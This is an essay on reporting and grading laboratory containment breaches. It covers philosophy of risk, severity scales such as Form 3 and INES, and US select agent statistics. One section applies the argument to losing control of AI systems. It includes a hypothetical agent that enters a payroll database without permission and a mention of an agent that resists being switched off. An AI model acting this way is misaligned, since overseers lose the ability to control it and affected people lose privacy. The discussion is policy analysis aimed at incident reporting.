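A laboratory imposes risks on people who can't see inside it. Its staff accept those risks for themselves, and governments accept them on behalf of the neighbours, on the understanding that the cabinets work, the workers are trained and the freezers have locks. A breach means that some part of this arrangement has failed. People who break the terms of an arrangement owe the other side an explanation, so on this account a laboratory should explain a breach by reporting it, whether or not anybody fell ill.

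Even philosophers who deny that risk is a harm can support the view that a harmless breach is a wrong. Bowen and Rowe, for example, both think that endangering people can wrong them. Rowe mentions one explanation, that you wrong people when you fail to treat them as entitled to a justification. Maheshwari (2024), in *A unificationist approach to wrongful pure risking*, looks for the explanation in the act that the person risked committing, so a drunk driver wrongs the pedestrian he misses because hitting her would have been wrong. Jotwell's *Are Risks Wrong?* (2013), a review of Oberdiek's work, points out that if risking is wrong, it shouldn't matter that no injury followed.

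The legal philosopher Heidi Hurd has argued that it is circular to call risking itself a wrong. In her view, to risk is to risk doing some wrong, and that wrong can't be the risking itself. Placani answers by separating the action from its possible outcome. Leaving a cabinet unrepaired and giving a colleague plague are different events, and each can be wrong for its own reasons.

A more practical difficulty is that many breaches are nobody's fault. If a researcher checks a glove and follows every rule, and the glove tears anyway, it is hard to say that the laboratory has wronged anyone. The best reply is that the terms on which people accept a laboratory's risks cover accidents as well as misconduct. People who can't inspect a laboratory might tolerate an occasional failure, but only if they hear about it when it happens. The laboratory would then wrong them by hiding the tear, even though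 the tear itself wrongs nobody.

That reply relies partly on the warning account, because one reason to insist on hearing about failures is to protect yourself from the next one. But staff and neighbours also need to know how often containment fails so they can decide whether they still accept the arrangement, and that reason doesn't depend on any particular injury.

### Four harmless breaches

Most scratches that never cause an infection still cause ordinary harms, so they don't test the harm account. Philosophers argue about "pure" risks, which never lead to injury and which the person at risk never learns about. A researcher who feels the needle go in knows about the risk, and the fear, the blood tests and the weeks of temperature checks are harms under any theory of risk. On the warning account, the laboratory should report while the outcome is still unknown, and the worker's later good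 health doesn't make the report a mistake. Treating the breach as a wrong adds little if the laboratory took every precaution, since researchers accept some chance of a needle-stick, but it adds a good deal if a manager tells the researcher to keep quiet.

The question of pure risk arises when a laboratory discovers a breach after the incubation period has passed. Suppose an inspector finds in June that a cabinet's filter leaked throughout March, and that the people who worked beside it never fell ill. On Finkelstein's view, the risk harmed them in March without their noticing, but on Rowe's view the risk itself did them no harm. By June it is too late for treatment, although investigators may still trace the filter to a bad batch.

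Telling the workers could cause the first real distress. Bowen imagines somebody who plays Russian roulette on a sleeping housemate and frightens her only by telling her about it the next morning. A person who cared only about injury might therefore tell the filter's manufacturer and not the staff. The view that the breach wronged the staff seems better here. They breathed that air on the understanding that the filter worked, so they have a claim to know that it didn't.

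If a technician spills a strain too weak to cause disease, the harm account gives no reason to report it, since the spill harmed nobody. This holds even if the technician thought the strain was dangerous, a case much like Rowe's blank cartridge. But the same technician may handle the dangerous strain in the same way next week, so on the warning account the laboratory can learn from the spill without anyone being hurt. Whether the spill wrongs anyone depends on what the laboratory promised, and neighbours who agreed to light precautions for a harmless strain have little to complain about.

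The harm account is weakest when a missing vial turns up intact. If the vial spent six hours closed in the wrong freezer, it is hard to name anyone who was harmed. An observer who knew where it was would have put the risk to the town close to zero, so it is also hard to argue that the slight risk harmed residents. The loss can still count as a wrong, because the laboratory had undertaken to know where its pathogens were and for six hours it didn't. It can also count as a warning, because an inventory system that loses track of a vial might also fail to reveal a theft. Reporting the loss early gives the police time to look for the vial while it is still missing.

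### What the law seems to assume

US law doesn't consistently follow any one of these accounts. Laboratories must report a loss even after they have recovered the material, which injury alone can hardly explain. The rule makes sense if its purpose is to hold laboratories to their commitment, or to expose poor inventory tracking and start a search early.

The exclusion of weakened strains is evidence for the opposite view, because it shows that the rule depends partly on danger and that a broken procedure isn't always enough to require a report. But it doesn't show that danger is itself a harm. Someone who thinks only injuries matter would also be less concerned about a strain that can't injure anyone, and so would someone who thinks people set stricter terms for more dangerous work.

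The select agent rule on releases also leaves the agencies without some useful evidence, as the cases of the torn glove and the leaking centrifuge showed, so learning is probably not its main purpose. The view that a breach is a warning can still explain the rule, because reports also help get exposed people treated in time. The NIH's requirement to report violations is closer to the view that a breach is a wrong, since a laboratory can break a rule without endangering anyone.

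None of this requires the harm account, which would make things much harder, as the law of compensation shows. Rowe notes that a person suing in tort, the branch of law that covers negligence, is entitled to compensation only for a foreseeable loss or harm. *Against Liability for Private Risk-Exposure* (Scheuerman, 2024) describes US courts as intractably divided over whether people can sue over a risk of future injury, and argues that such suits shouldn't be allowed because risk alone doesn't set back anyone's interests. A reporting rule can avoid this dispute, because a laboratory that reports a breach isn't admitting that it owes anyone compensation.

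### Losing control of AI

If people permanently lost control of an AI system but it kept running the power grid perfectly, it isn't obvious whether anything bad would have happened.

The *International AI Safety Report 2026* leaves the question open. It defines loss of control as a situation in which one or more AI systems are no longer under anyone's control and regaining it would be "either extremely costly or impossible". The definition doesn't mention injury. Gruetzemacher (2026), in *AI Loss of Control Incident Management*, adopts the definition and adds that even irreversible cases will not always end in catastrophe, though they would probably leave people with a worse future than they could have had.

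Other definitions of loss of control include the resulting damage. Chin, Chiodo and colleagues (2026), in *Reframing AI Loss of Control*, cite one in which oversight fails and this leads to "unintended and potentially catastrophic consequences". *Signals in the Noise* (2026) quotes another that refers to outcomes the operator can no longer prevent. Under such definitions, the well-run power grid might not count as a loss of control, and the wording would settle a question that should be argued.

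*When Autonomy Breaks* (2025) argues that losing autonomy is bad in itself. People have an interest in directing their own lives, and a slave with a kind master can't do so, even if well fed and happy. Humanity would be in a similar position under AI systems it couldn't correct, and no reward could make up for that. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) likewise treats permanent disempowerment as a disaster distinct from extinction or the collapse of civilisation. Officials could keep their titles and formal powers but have no real influence over what AI systems did.

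One objection is that people regularly give up control to others, such as pilots and surgeons, and are often better off for it. Chin and colleagues also describe the philosopher Sven Nyholm's argument that control over yourself is usually good but control over others can amount to slavery, so some forms of control over AI might be bad too. Defenders can reply that passengers give up control only until the flight ends. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* limits its claim in this way, counting only a permanent loss of influence and excluding temporary delegation or temporary interruptions.

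Chin and colleagues define control as the ability to set attainable goals and reliably achieve them. They give the example of a farmer who has a great harvest but goes hungry because he can't cook. On their view, humanity might keep control of the things it cares about without directly controlling AI systems. It might also lose that control through AI disruption, even if no AI system gains control.

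This suggests that the two sides are partly talking about different things. Control over your own life is plausibly good in itself, while control over software is good because of what it protects, which may include the first kind of control. If that is right, permanently losing control of the power grid would be bad even if it kept supplying electricity, because people would have lost the ability to decide how to run it.

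A small AI control failure isn't necessarily bad in itself. In the earlier example, an agent enters a payroll database without permission, looks around and leaves. Nobody loses the ability to run their own life. Employees may object that it read their salaries, but that is an ordinary privacy complaint. Placani's argument from dignity doesn't apply either if nobody intended any harm. The view that a breach is a wrong explains this case better, since the staff accepted the agent on the understanding that it would stay within its task. The company owes them the explanation because it set the agent to work.

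The warning account probably provides the strongest reason to report the payroll incident. Bouke (2026), in *A Competing-Hazards Systematization of Loss of Control in Autonomous Agents*, recounts that a United Nations scientific panel took the largest of a recent series of AI control failures as an early warning, and called for incident reporting like that in aviation and medicine. Bouke also shows what such reports would have to contain. The chance that an agent does something outside its scope on a given attempt is

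*e* = *a* × *b*,

where *a* is the chance that it tries and *b* is the chance that its surroundings let the action through. Suppose one agent tries on 10% of attempts and its controls block 99% of those. Another tries on only 0.1% of attempts but has no controls to stop it. Both succeed once in a thousand attempts. The first would be far more dangerous if somebody removed its controls, and a record of successful crossings alone would not reveal the difference.

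Researchers can find out whether small breaches predict serious ones only by comparing the two, and they can't do that if developers don't disclose the small ones. Many small breaches may well not predict serious ones. An agent that opened the wrong folder because it misread an instruction, for example, may have little in common with one that would resist being switched off.

### What a reporting duty needs

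A government can require reports without deciding whether risk is a harm or whether control is good in itself. It only has to accept that some harmless breaches have the same causes as harmful ones, and that the people who discover a breach often can't tell which kind it is. People who agree with Finkelstein have a further reason to support the requirement, as do people who think the laboratory or developer has broken its word. Rowe and Bowen could support it too, since neither thinks a risk has to be a harm to matter.

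The disagreement becomes important once somebody has to write the details.

| Design choice | If the breach is a warning | If exposure is a harm | If the breach breaks agreed terms |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who must hear about it | Whoever can treat people or fix the cause | The people exposed | The people who accepted the risk, or a regulator acting for them |
| Common, well-understood breaches | Totals or a sample may be enough | A record for each person exposed | An explanation of each breach |
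| Breaches that endangered nobody | Report if the cause could recur | No report | Report if the terms covered them |
| Breaches found too late for treatment | Report if there is still something to learn | Report, because the harm has already happened | Report, because the explanation is overdue |
| Naming the laboratory or developer | Optional, and secrecy may encourage reporting | Necessary if people can claim compensation | Necessary |

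A further choice, peculiar to AI, is whether to require a report when people gradually hand control to a system. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* counts passively ceding control as a form of loss of control, alongside cases where an AI system actively undermines it. Imagine a company that lets an AI system take over more and more decisions until nobody there could take them back. The system makes good decisions and never exceeds its permissions, because the company keeps widening them. A rule that requires a report when a system crosses a limit would never apply. Someone who values control only for its results might accept that, at least until the arrangement began to look dangerous, but someone who thinks control is good in itself would want the company to report the handover, preferably before it became irreversible.

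## How the severity of a laboratory breach is graded

After a laboratory reports a breach, someone has to judge how serious it is, which can affect how fast officials respond and whom they warn. This judgement is difficult because a breach that is serious in one respect may be trivial in another.

### Five meanings of "serious"

A breach may be serious because the pathogen is dangerous. In its draft policy, NIH lists the factors that contribute to this danger, including the severity of the illness, the share of patients who die, the dose needed to infect, how fast the agent spreads and how long it survives in the environment. It also considers whether people have immunity and whether drugs or vaccines exist. A pathogen can be more dangerous than another on some factors and less dangerous on others. Ebola virus kills a large share of the people it infects but spreads mainly through contact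 with body fluids. A new influenza virus could kill a far smaller share and still cause more deaths, because it spreads through the air.

How far the pathogen got is a separate measure of severity. The room and its airflow can still contain a virus that leaks from a cabinet into the laboratory, but no barrier remains once a virus leaves through the drains. The number of people exposed is another measure, since a small spill in a crowded room can expose more people than a large one in an empty corridor.

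Officials can also grade a breach by the treatment people needed, or by whether anyone caught the disease and passed it on. These measures often give different results because doctors treat people as a precaution. *Canadian laboratory incidents with human pathogens and toxins* (Balbontin, Gauthier and colleagues, 2024) counted 781 people exposed in reported laboratory incidents from 2016 to 2022. Of these, 717 received some medical attention, from a consultation to a course of drugs, but only 25 had a confirmed or suspected infection. Nobody can usually know on the day of the accident whether someone has been infected.

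### The box on Form 3

APHIS/CDC's *Report of a Release/Loss/Theft*, or Form 3, has a box for the severity of the incident with four options: negligible, low, moderate and high. (APHIS is the Agriculture Department's inspection service for animal and plant health.)

Most of the separate questions have their own fields elsewhere on the form. The laboratory gives the agent's name, strain and quantity. If there was a release, it ticks how far the agent got: past primary containment such as a safety cabinet, past secondary containment such as the laboratory, or past every barrier the facility has. It gives the number of people, animals and plants exposed, and how many of the people were laboratory staff. For the medical response, it can tick no treatment, a physical evaluation, a fever or symptom watch, blood tests, or antibiotics and other preventive drugs.

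The field for infection is less detailed. A single "yes" covers a laboratory-acquired infection, an outbreak in agriculture and an outbreak in the environment, so one sick technician and an epidemic on the surrounding farms get the same answer. Officials have to read the written timeline at the end of the form to tell them apart.

The agencies do not explain how to choose among the four grades. The Federal Select Agent Program's instructions for the form cover the severity box with a general direction to "enter complete data or select all that apply". The guides to the electronic version add little. The Federal Select Agent Program's *APHIS/CDC Form 3 Quick Reference Guide* tells users to pick the severity that "best fits" and says they may consider "impact, consequences, etc." The CDC's *Form 3 Submission Quick Reference Guide* says, "Use your best judgement".

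Suppose three laboratories each have a needle-stick with plague bacteria. One ticks "high" because plague can kill, another ticks "low" because the researcher took antibiotics and feels well, and the third ticks "negligible" because the bacteria never left the cabinet. All three have followed the instructions, so if the number of "high" reports doubled the next year, the agencies could not tell from the ratings alone whether accidents had become worse or laboratory staff had become more anxious.

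A laboratory grades its own accident, so it may also be tempted to choose the milder word. The person who signs the form certifies that it is accurate, and a knowingly false statement can lead to a fine or prison. But it would be hard to prove that "low" was false, because nobody has defined the term.

The vagueness of the grades does limited harm, because a laboratory must notify the agencies immediately of any release, whatever grade it later chooses. The grade may also be a useful sign of how worried the people at the scene were. This is most likely to help with losses and thefts, where the laboratory uses the same four grades but often can't yet say whether anybody was exposed. But the grades are nearly useless to officials who want to compare severity between laboratories or add it up over time.

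### Canada's definitions

The Public Health Agency of Canada uses a longer scale with five defined levels: negligible, minor, moderate, major and catastrophic. The person reporting an exposure chooses the level by considering the risk to the individual, to other staff and to public health. A major incident, for instance, involves a high risk of disease among staff and a significant risk to the public.

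Balbontin and colleagues analysed 361 exposure incidents. Reporters rated 84% of them negligible or minor and 12% moderate. They rated two major and none catastrophic. Both major incidents involved a suspected infection, and in one, investigators could not establish whether the worker caught the disease in the laboratory or in a local outbreak. Ten other incidents led to confirmed infections, but reporters rated none of those major.

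This isn't necessarily a mistake, because the Canadian levels measure risk more than outcome, and a confirmed infection may be mild and pose no threat to anyone else. But the definitions depend on words such as "moderate" and "high", which the person giving the rating still has to interpret. Balbontin and colleagues call the rating subjective, and note that this person may have learned about the accident from somebody else.

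The rating also depends only on risk to people. Reporters assign it when they investigate an exposure, and the Canadian figures include no severity ratings for another 355 incidents that exposed nobody, such as missing microbes and accidental releases.

### Grading by destination

NIH's August 2026 draft has no severity scale. The proposed reporting template (NIH, 2026) has fields for the biosafety level, the type of incident and the material involved, but none for severity and no separate one for the number of people exposed. Injuries and treatment go in a written narrative. In effect, incidents are graded by where their reports are sent.

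The draft's triggers, described earlier, determine which incidents go to NIH and which stay with the institution. For those that go to NIH, the agency would expect notice within 24 hours and a full report within 30 days. Minor spills of low-risk agents would generally still need no report.

The advantage of this method is that much of it depends on facts that are easy to check, such as the room's biosafety level. Two biosafety officers are more likely to agree on those facts than on whether an accident was "moderate".

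The method does not rank the reports that reach NIH. A confirmed infection and a missing committee approval would both be due within 24 hours, and NIH staff would have to decide which to read first. The number of people exposed would not affect where an incident is reported. If twenty people at level 2 were exposed and none needed treatment specific to the agent, the incident would be reported only within the institution unless it posed a risk to the community or met another trigger.

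### When a government must tell the World Health Organization

If a breach might spread disease across borders, the government may also have to report it. The International Health Regulations, a binding agreement among nearly all countries, require governments to notify the World Health Organization (WHO) of any event that may amount to an international public health emergency. Governments use Annex 2 of the Regulations to decide which events qualify.

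Four diseases always require notification, even if there is only one case: smallpox, polio caused by the wild virus, severe acute respiratory syndrome (SARS) and human influenza of a new subtype. For other events, officials ask four questions:

- Is the public health impact serious?
- Is the event unusual or unexpected?
- Is there a significant risk of international spread?
- Is there a significant risk of restrictions on international travel or trade?

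If the answer to any two of the questions is yes, the government must notify WHO. Officials must always go through the questions for certain diseases, including pneumonic plague and Ebola. The Regulations call for countries to be able to assess reports of urgent events within 48 hours. Article 6, in the text published by the Council of the EU, requires them to notify WHO within 24 hours of the assessment.

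A laboratory breach could meet this test before anybody fell ill, because the Regulations define an event to include "an occurrence that creates a potential for disease". Most breaches would fall well short of it. A needle-stick that infects nobody, for example, has no serious public health impact and no obvious way to spread abroad. But if a researcher caught SARS from a sample, the government would have to notify WHO, even if the researcher recovered in a week and infected nobody else.

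Annex 2 is a threshold, so it does not distinguish an event that just meets two criteria from one that overwhelmingly meets all four. Unlike any of the laboratory forms, it also covers how other countries are likely to react. An outbreak among cattle with little effect on human health could still lead to trade restrictions. This criterion suits an agreement meant partly to limit disruption to travel and trade, but it makes Annex 2 a poor guide to how badly containment failed.

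### What the nuclear industry does differently

The nuclear industry has a public scale, the International Nuclear Event Scale (INES), that can rate a containment failure even if it had no consequences. Experts convened by the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) and the nuclear agency of the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development created it in 1990 to give engineers, journalists and the public a common way to describe how much an event matters for safety.

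The IAEA's *INES The International Nuclear and Radiological Event Scale User's Manual* (2009) divides events into seven levels. Levels 1 to 3 are "incidents" and levels 4 to 7 are "accidents". An event with no safety significance is level 0. Each level is meant to be roughly ten times as severe as the one below. The Chernobyl disaster of 1986 is level 7, the Three Mile Island accident of 1979 is level 5, and an event in which radiation kills one person is level 4.

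Officials rate three areas separately and use the highest rating as the final one. The first is the effect on people and the environment. The second is the effect on barriers and controls inside a major facility, which covers a reactor core that melts but stays within its containment. The third is "defence in depth", the layers of protection that keep a single failure from becoming an accident.

INES can rate harmless events because it considers defence in depth. The IAEA explains that the vast majority of events are failures of equipment or procedure, and that a scale based only on consequences would rate the many harmless ones at zero. Level 1 therefore covers only weakened defences. For some facilities, officials work out how bad the accident would have been if every safeguard had failed, then count the independent safety layers that remained. They can add one level if the event revealed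 inadequate procedures, a poor safety culture, or a cause that could disable several safeguards at once.

On the International Nuclear and Radiological Event Scale (INES), an event with no actual consequences can't be rated above level 3, and can reach level 3 only at a facility where a major accident was possible. A similar scale for laboratories could give a low rating to the centrifuge leak that the select agent program excused, because one layer of containment failed and another held.

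The IAEA also keeps the emergency response out of the rating. If officials evacuate a town quickly, its residents may receive small doses from a very large release. The upper levels therefore depend on how much radioactive material escaped, and a precautionary evacuation does not raise the rating. NIH's level 2 test does count treatment, so a cautious doctor could make a minor exposure reportable to NIH by treating it. The IAEA's approach seems better for measuring how badly containment failed.

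INES does not create a duty to report, which the IAEA leaves to each country. The IAEA asks governments to share events at level 2 or above voluntarily, within 24 hours if possible. The NRC, the US nuclear regulator, does not require the companies it licenses to classify events on the scale, but it has committed to send ratings to the IAEA for events that meet the agreed criteria. The IAEA also warns against using the ratings to compare the safety of facilities or countries, because countries report minor events differently and serious events are too rare for a useful comparison.

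### A proposed biological scale

In *Marburg biosafety and biosecurity scale (MBBS)*, Dickmann, Apfel and colleagues (2015) proposed a laboratory counterpart to INES that runs from 0 to 7. It has one branch for accidents and another for security threats, such as research that somebody could use to make a weapon. The branches merge at level 4. An accident's grade depends on its effects on staff, containment and the environment, criteria that closely resemble the three areas of INES.

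Levels 0 to 3 cover incidents that could happen in routine laboratory work. For example, if foot-and-mouth virus escaped through a damaged sewage system and caused a limited number of infections, the incident would be level 3. Levels 4 to 7 cover accidents or attacks with an outside cause, and the level increases as the effects spread from local to regional, national and international.

The lower half of this scale would improve on the Form 3 box because it grades containment in its own right. The upper half is less convincing because it combines the cause of an event with its extent. If a routine, unintended leak started an international epidemic, its extent would suggest level 7, but its cause would suggest level 3 or below. The IAEA avoids this problem by excluding malicious acts from INES.

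A biological scale would also lack a common unit. For large releases, the IAEA converts different radioactive substances into an equivalent quantity of iodine-131, so officials can compare them directly. Nobody can do the same for ricin and smallpox, because smallpox virus multiplies in each person it infects, while ricin is a toxin and cannot multiply.

Dickmann and colleagues presented their scale as a concept and left it to others to show that it was useful. Neither Form 3 nor NIH's draft template uses it.

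### Three accidents compared

A researcher working inside a safety cabinet in a level 3 laboratory might prick a finger with a needle carrying plague bacteria and start antibiotics the same day.

In another level 3 laboratory, a steriliser fails to reach its full temperature, leaving live bacteria that cause tularaemia in the waste. The waste goes to a landfill before anyone notices the fault, and a bag splits near six workers. Doctors consider the exposure slight and monitor the workers for fever.

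In a level 4 laboratory, a worker tears a pressurised suit while dissecting an animal infected with Ebola virus. The skin underneath is unbroken, but the worker still goes on a fever watch.

| Question | Needle-stick | Failed steriliser | Torn suit | Most serious |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| How dangerous is the agent? | Plague: often fatal if untreated, but antibiotics usually work | Tularaemia: treatable and does not spread between people | Ebola: often fatal and spreads between people | Torn suit |
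| How far did it get? | Into a finger, but not out of the cabinet | Outside every barrier of the facility | Inside the suit at most, and not out of the laboratory | Failed steriliser |
| How many people may have been exposed? | 1 | 6 | 1 | Failed steriliser |
| What was the medical response? | Antibiotics | Fever watch | Fever watch | Needle-stick |
| Did infection or spread follow? | Not yet known | Not yet known | Not yet known | Tie |

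Each accident is the most serious by at least one measure, so a laboratory could defend almost any grade on Form 3. Even the ranking by agent depends on the kind of danger. The bacteria that cause tularaemia can survive for weeks in water and soil, so they would rank above Ebola virus if the concern were a contaminated landfill.

If nobody falls ill, a scale based on outcomes would eventually put all three at the bottom, including the one that sent live bacteria out of the building. NIH's draft would not separate them either, because all three happened at level 3 or 4 and would have to be reported to NIH, assuming the draft applies to select agents. Annex 2 would probably not require a government to notify WHO of any of them, though officials would have to go through the four questions if the worker in the torn suit developed Ebola.

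The failed steriliser would probably rank highest on a scale that rated weakened defences, because no layer of containment was left and the same fault may have affected every load since the last successful test. If staff had ignored a warning light, the safety culture rule could raise the rating further.

If a biological scale applied the INES rule that the highest result determines the rating to all five questions, every pinhole in a glove near Ebola virus would receive the top grade because of the agent alone. INES avoids this by using the danger of the material to set the maximum rating for weakened defences. The number and strength of the remaining safeguards then determine how close an event comes to that maximum.

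## How reports are handled and what the records show

A select agent release starts the same procedure whatever severity grade the laboratory gives it. The laboratory looks after the people involved, notifies the government immediately and sends a full report within a week. Officials then decide whether they agree with the laboratory's account. Few reports involve an infection or lead to a penalty, and the published totals are easy to misread.

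### One needle-stick, step by step

Suppose a researcher in a registered level 3 laboratory pricks a finger with a needle carrying plague bacteria. The researcher washes the wound and sees the occupational health service, which would probably start antibiotics that day. The laboratory must also notify the Federal Select Agent Program immediately. Registered laboratories use the program's online system, and the regulations let others telephone, fax or email.

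Under APHIS and CDC guidance, the laboratory has seven calendar days to send Form 3, so it is due by the following Monday. The laboratory's responsible official, who answers to the government for its compliance, signs the form. Besides the details described earlier, the form covers the protective equipment the researcher wore, any internal investigation, the root cause if the laboratory has found one, and the corrective actions it has taken.

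A week is often too short to learn whether the accident did any damage. Brucellosis, for example, can take weeks or months to cause symptoms. Finding the root cause can also take longer if somebody has to test equipment.

The agencies then review the report and sometimes conclude that the incident was not reportable. Annual reports to Congress, which the CDC (2017) released after a freedom-of-information request, include several such cases. In 2008, laboratories submitted 154 forms, of which 38 did not describe a reportable loss or release. In 2015, the agencies set aside 32 of 233 release reports because the spills had stayed within the primary barriers and exposed nobody.

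Reports of losses normally go to the FBI as well, and the explanation is usually ordinary. Laboratories reported nine losses in 2024. In one case the laboratory recovered its material, and the other eight resulted from poor records, such as failing to note that somebody had used or destroyed a sample. Between 2003 and 2006, three laboratories could not account for infected mice. Investigators believed that other mice had eaten them or that staff had sterilised them by mistake along with the bedding.

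Medical follow-up continues after the form is submitted. In 2013, doctors were already monitoring a worker after a suspected release when a blood test found antibodies against *Brucella*. Symptoms appeared shortly afterwards, and the worker quickly started antibiotics and recovered. Another worker that year tested positive for exposure to the bacterium that causes melioidosis, a potentially fatal infection, and took antibiotics before any symptoms appeared. These two cases are good evidence that an early report can protect the person exposed.

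The laboratory also has to work out why the accident happened, and the obvious cause may not be the most useful one. Between 2003 and 2006, three workers caught tularaemia while handling a virulent strain under level 2 conditions. These didn't protect them from a possible aerosol, but the workers were using level 2 because somebody had misidentified the strain. More safety cabinets would have protected those three workers but wouldn't have stopped the next misidentified strain from going to the wrong laboratory.

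### Seven days or thirty

NIH's current guidelines give laboratories 30 days to write the full report on incidents that don't need immediate notice. Its 2026 draft would require notice within 24 hours and the full report within 30 days.

NIH's draft template lets an institution submit a first notice with what it knows about the laboratory and the incident, and leave the detailed narrative and root cause for the final report. The final report must describe the corrective actions and give a timetable for any not yet carried out. The institution's biosafety committee would review the incident, and NIH could ask for more information or require further action.

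The draft combines a fast warning with a slower investigation, which seems sensible. The select agent program also separates the two steps, but its seven-day limit means officials may receive the full form before the investigation is finished. They get the basic facts sooner, though, which matters if other laboratories are using the same faulty equipment.

### What officials can do to a laboratory

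A laboratory that reports a release has not necessarily broken a rule. If officials find serious violations, the mildest formal response is a corrective action plan. The laboratory agrees to make specific repairs by set dates, and the program monitors its progress. The plan is voluntary, but a laboratory that declines one has 30 days to fix the problems or face suspension or revocation of its registration.

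The program can suspend all or part of a laboratory's registration, so a problem in one building doesn't have to stop work in another. It reserves revocation for the most serious cases and for laboratories that repeatedly fail to comply. It can also refer a laboratory to investigators at the health or agriculture department, who may seek a fine, and it notifies the FBI of possible crimes.

Officials rarely use the strongest of these powers. The Federal Select Agent Program revoked one commercial laboratory's registration in 2023. In 2024 it received 282 reports of losses and releases, started one corrective action plan, and referred one laboratory to investigators for failures in that laboratory's inventory and records. It has referred between zero and seven laboratories a year since 2015.

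One of the larger penalties in the older records followed an escape of brucellosis from a facility that was studying the disease. In 2008, a routine test found the disease in one cow from a healthy herd next to the facility. The agencies suspended the facility's research, and the Agriculture Department's investigators fined it $425,000 after finding apparent violations of the regulations.

These powers are poorly suited to the laboratories that now file most of the reports, because a hospital laboratory that meets the exemption conditions has no registration for the program to suspend or revoke.

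Under its draft policy, NIH could add conditions to an award, terminate it, or consider a violation when deciding on future funding. An institution that receives NIH money for other work could therefore face these penalties over an accident in research NIH did not fund, if it had failed to comply with the policy.

### The 273 reports of 2024

Of the 273 release reports in 2024, 83 came from registered laboratories and 190 from unregistered ones. The Federal Select Agent Program agreed with the laboratories that 42 of the releases carried minimal or no risk of exposure. It classed the other 231 as occupational exposures. In seven of those, the laboratory decided that nobody needed medical services. In the remaining 224, laboratories provided medical services to 945 people, none of whom fell ill.

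The program attributes 69 of these people to 41 registered laboratories and 876 to 190 unregistered ones. The laboratory counts add up to 231, the number of exposures, which suggests that all 42 low-risk releases came from registered laboratories and that every report from an unregistered laboratory involved an exposure. If so, about half of the releases in registered laboratories put nobody at real risk.

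The average exposure also involved fewer than two people in the registered laboratories and between four and five in the unregistered ones. A researcher who pricks a finger in a level 3 laboratory is often the only person exposed, but a diagnostic laboratory may have to follow up everyone who worked near an open culture that had not yet been identified.

### Laboratories that learned too late

A patient might arrive at a hospital with an unexplained fever. The doctor sends a blood sample to the laboratory, where a technician grows the bacteria and examines them on an open bench, as laboratories do with many ordinary samples. A few days later, a test identifies *Brucella*, a select agent. The technician and any colleagues who opened the plates or were close by have been working without the precautions it requires.

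The laboratory has to report the release even though it did not choose to work with a dangerous pathogen and may have followed its normal procedures throughout. USDA and HHS's *Report to Congress* (2021) shows that 84 of the 89 reports from unregistered laboratories in 2020 involved this kind of event, in which staff handled a select agent outside a safety cabinet or similar equipment. Registered laboratories filed only eight such reports, and more often reported equipment failures, spills, needle-sticks and faulty protective clothing.

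The number of these reports therefore depends partly on which infections patients have. Laboratories must notify the program separately when they identify a select agent in a sample, and those notifications rose from 1,142 in 2023 to 1,484 in 2024. Over the same period, identifications of the three regulated *Brucella* species in human samples rose from 152 to 229, and release reports from unregistered laboratories rose from 128 to 190, both increases of about half.

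The match may be partly a coincidence, because the program does not publish which pathogens were involved in the releases. But it offers a good explanation for the 2024 jump, even if no one became more careless. More infected samples reached laboratories, so more technicians handled them before the results came back. Reports from registered laboratories fell slightly, from 87 to 83.

### Why the totals rise and fall

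The agencies received 83 reports of theft, loss or release from February 2003 to the end of 2006, or about 21 a year. The number then rose to 71 in 2007, 116 in 2008, 243 in 2009 and 275 in 2010. Safety at American laboratories is unlikely to have worsened that quickly, so the number of reports is a poor measure of it.

Most of that growth came from one kind of report. In 2008, 35 reports of possible releases involved clinical or diagnostic samples and similar material. In 2010, 203 involved handling a select agent outside a cabinet or similar equipment, and 153 of those came from exempt laboratories. All other reports of possible releases fell from 68 to 47. The categories changed a little between the two years, but the increase is too large for that change to explain all of it. Diagnostic laboratories had probably been handling samples on open benches that turned out to contain select agents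 all along, and had started to report it.

The word "confirmed" can also mislead. The agencies listed three confirmed releases in 2010, and their report for 2014 counted 168 releases that met the regulatory criteria. These counts aren't comparable, although both appear in reports to Congress under the heading of releases. In the earlier reports, "confirmed" meant that a person or an animal had fallen ill, while the 2014 figure covered exposures and escapes whether or not illness followed.

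The table covers the years in which the official figures most clearly separate registered from unregistered laboratories. The 2018 figures come from a report to Congress that Judicial Watch, a conservative legal group, obtained.

| Year | Release reports | Registered laboratories | Unregistered laboratories | Workers who fell ill |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2011 | 235 | 111 | 124 | 1 |
| 2015 | 201 accepted, of 233 filed | 90 | 111 | 0 |
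| 2018 | 193 | 66 | 127 | 0 |
| 2020 | 158 | 69 | 89 | 1 |
| 2023 | 215 | 87 | 128 | 1 |
| 2024 | 273 | 83 | 190 | 0 |

The 2015 total often causes confusion. Laboratories filed 233 reports, the agencies accepted 201, and 199 of those represented exposures of laboratory workers, because the other two involved a plant disease. The series can appear to rise or fall depending on which figure is used for 2015.

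Registered laboratories filed fewer reports in 2024 than in 2011. They may have become safer, but they may also have done less work with select agents, as the number of registered laboratories has mostly declined since 2015. The reports alone are not enough to tell, because an accident rate requires a measure of the work done, such as the number of procedures or hours at the bench, and the published totals don't include one.

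The total number of reports will probably fall over the next few years, but that will also mean little, because the three *Brucella* species came off the list in January 2025. If the total does fall, officials should check how much of the drop is in diagnostic laboratories before they treat it as an improvement in safety.

### Infections are rarer and easier to count

Infections are a better measure of change over time, because a laboratory is less likely to overlook a sick worker than a torn glove. *Monitoring Select Agent Theft, Loss and Release Reports in the United States* (Henkel et al., 2012) reviewed 727 reports from 2004 to 2010 and found 11 laboratory-acquired infections, none of which killed anyone or spread to another person.

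The official figures for 2015 to 2018, 2020, 2023 and 2024 also cover seven years and record two illnesses. Chance alone would rarely produce a fall from 11 to two. But Henkel and colleagues counted infections, which don't always cause symptoms, so the difference in definitions may explain part of the fall.

The two recent illnesses also provide little evidence about modern laboratory barriers, because neither involved a failed safety cabinet or a torn suit. In 2020, a worker caught Q fever, a bacterial disease, through contact with infected animals. In 2023, a worker caught tularaemia from a cut while dissecting an infected animal at the outdoor site where it had been living. Both workers recovered. Unregistered organisations reported both cases.

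Even an infection can be hard to attribute. In 2012, two people who worked in select agent laboratories developed antibodies to the bacterium that causes Q fever. One also worked with vaccine strains, and the other treated large animals as a vet, so the agencies did not count either as a confirmed laboratory infection. This was reasonable, but it means that infections may have occurred even in years when none were confirmed.

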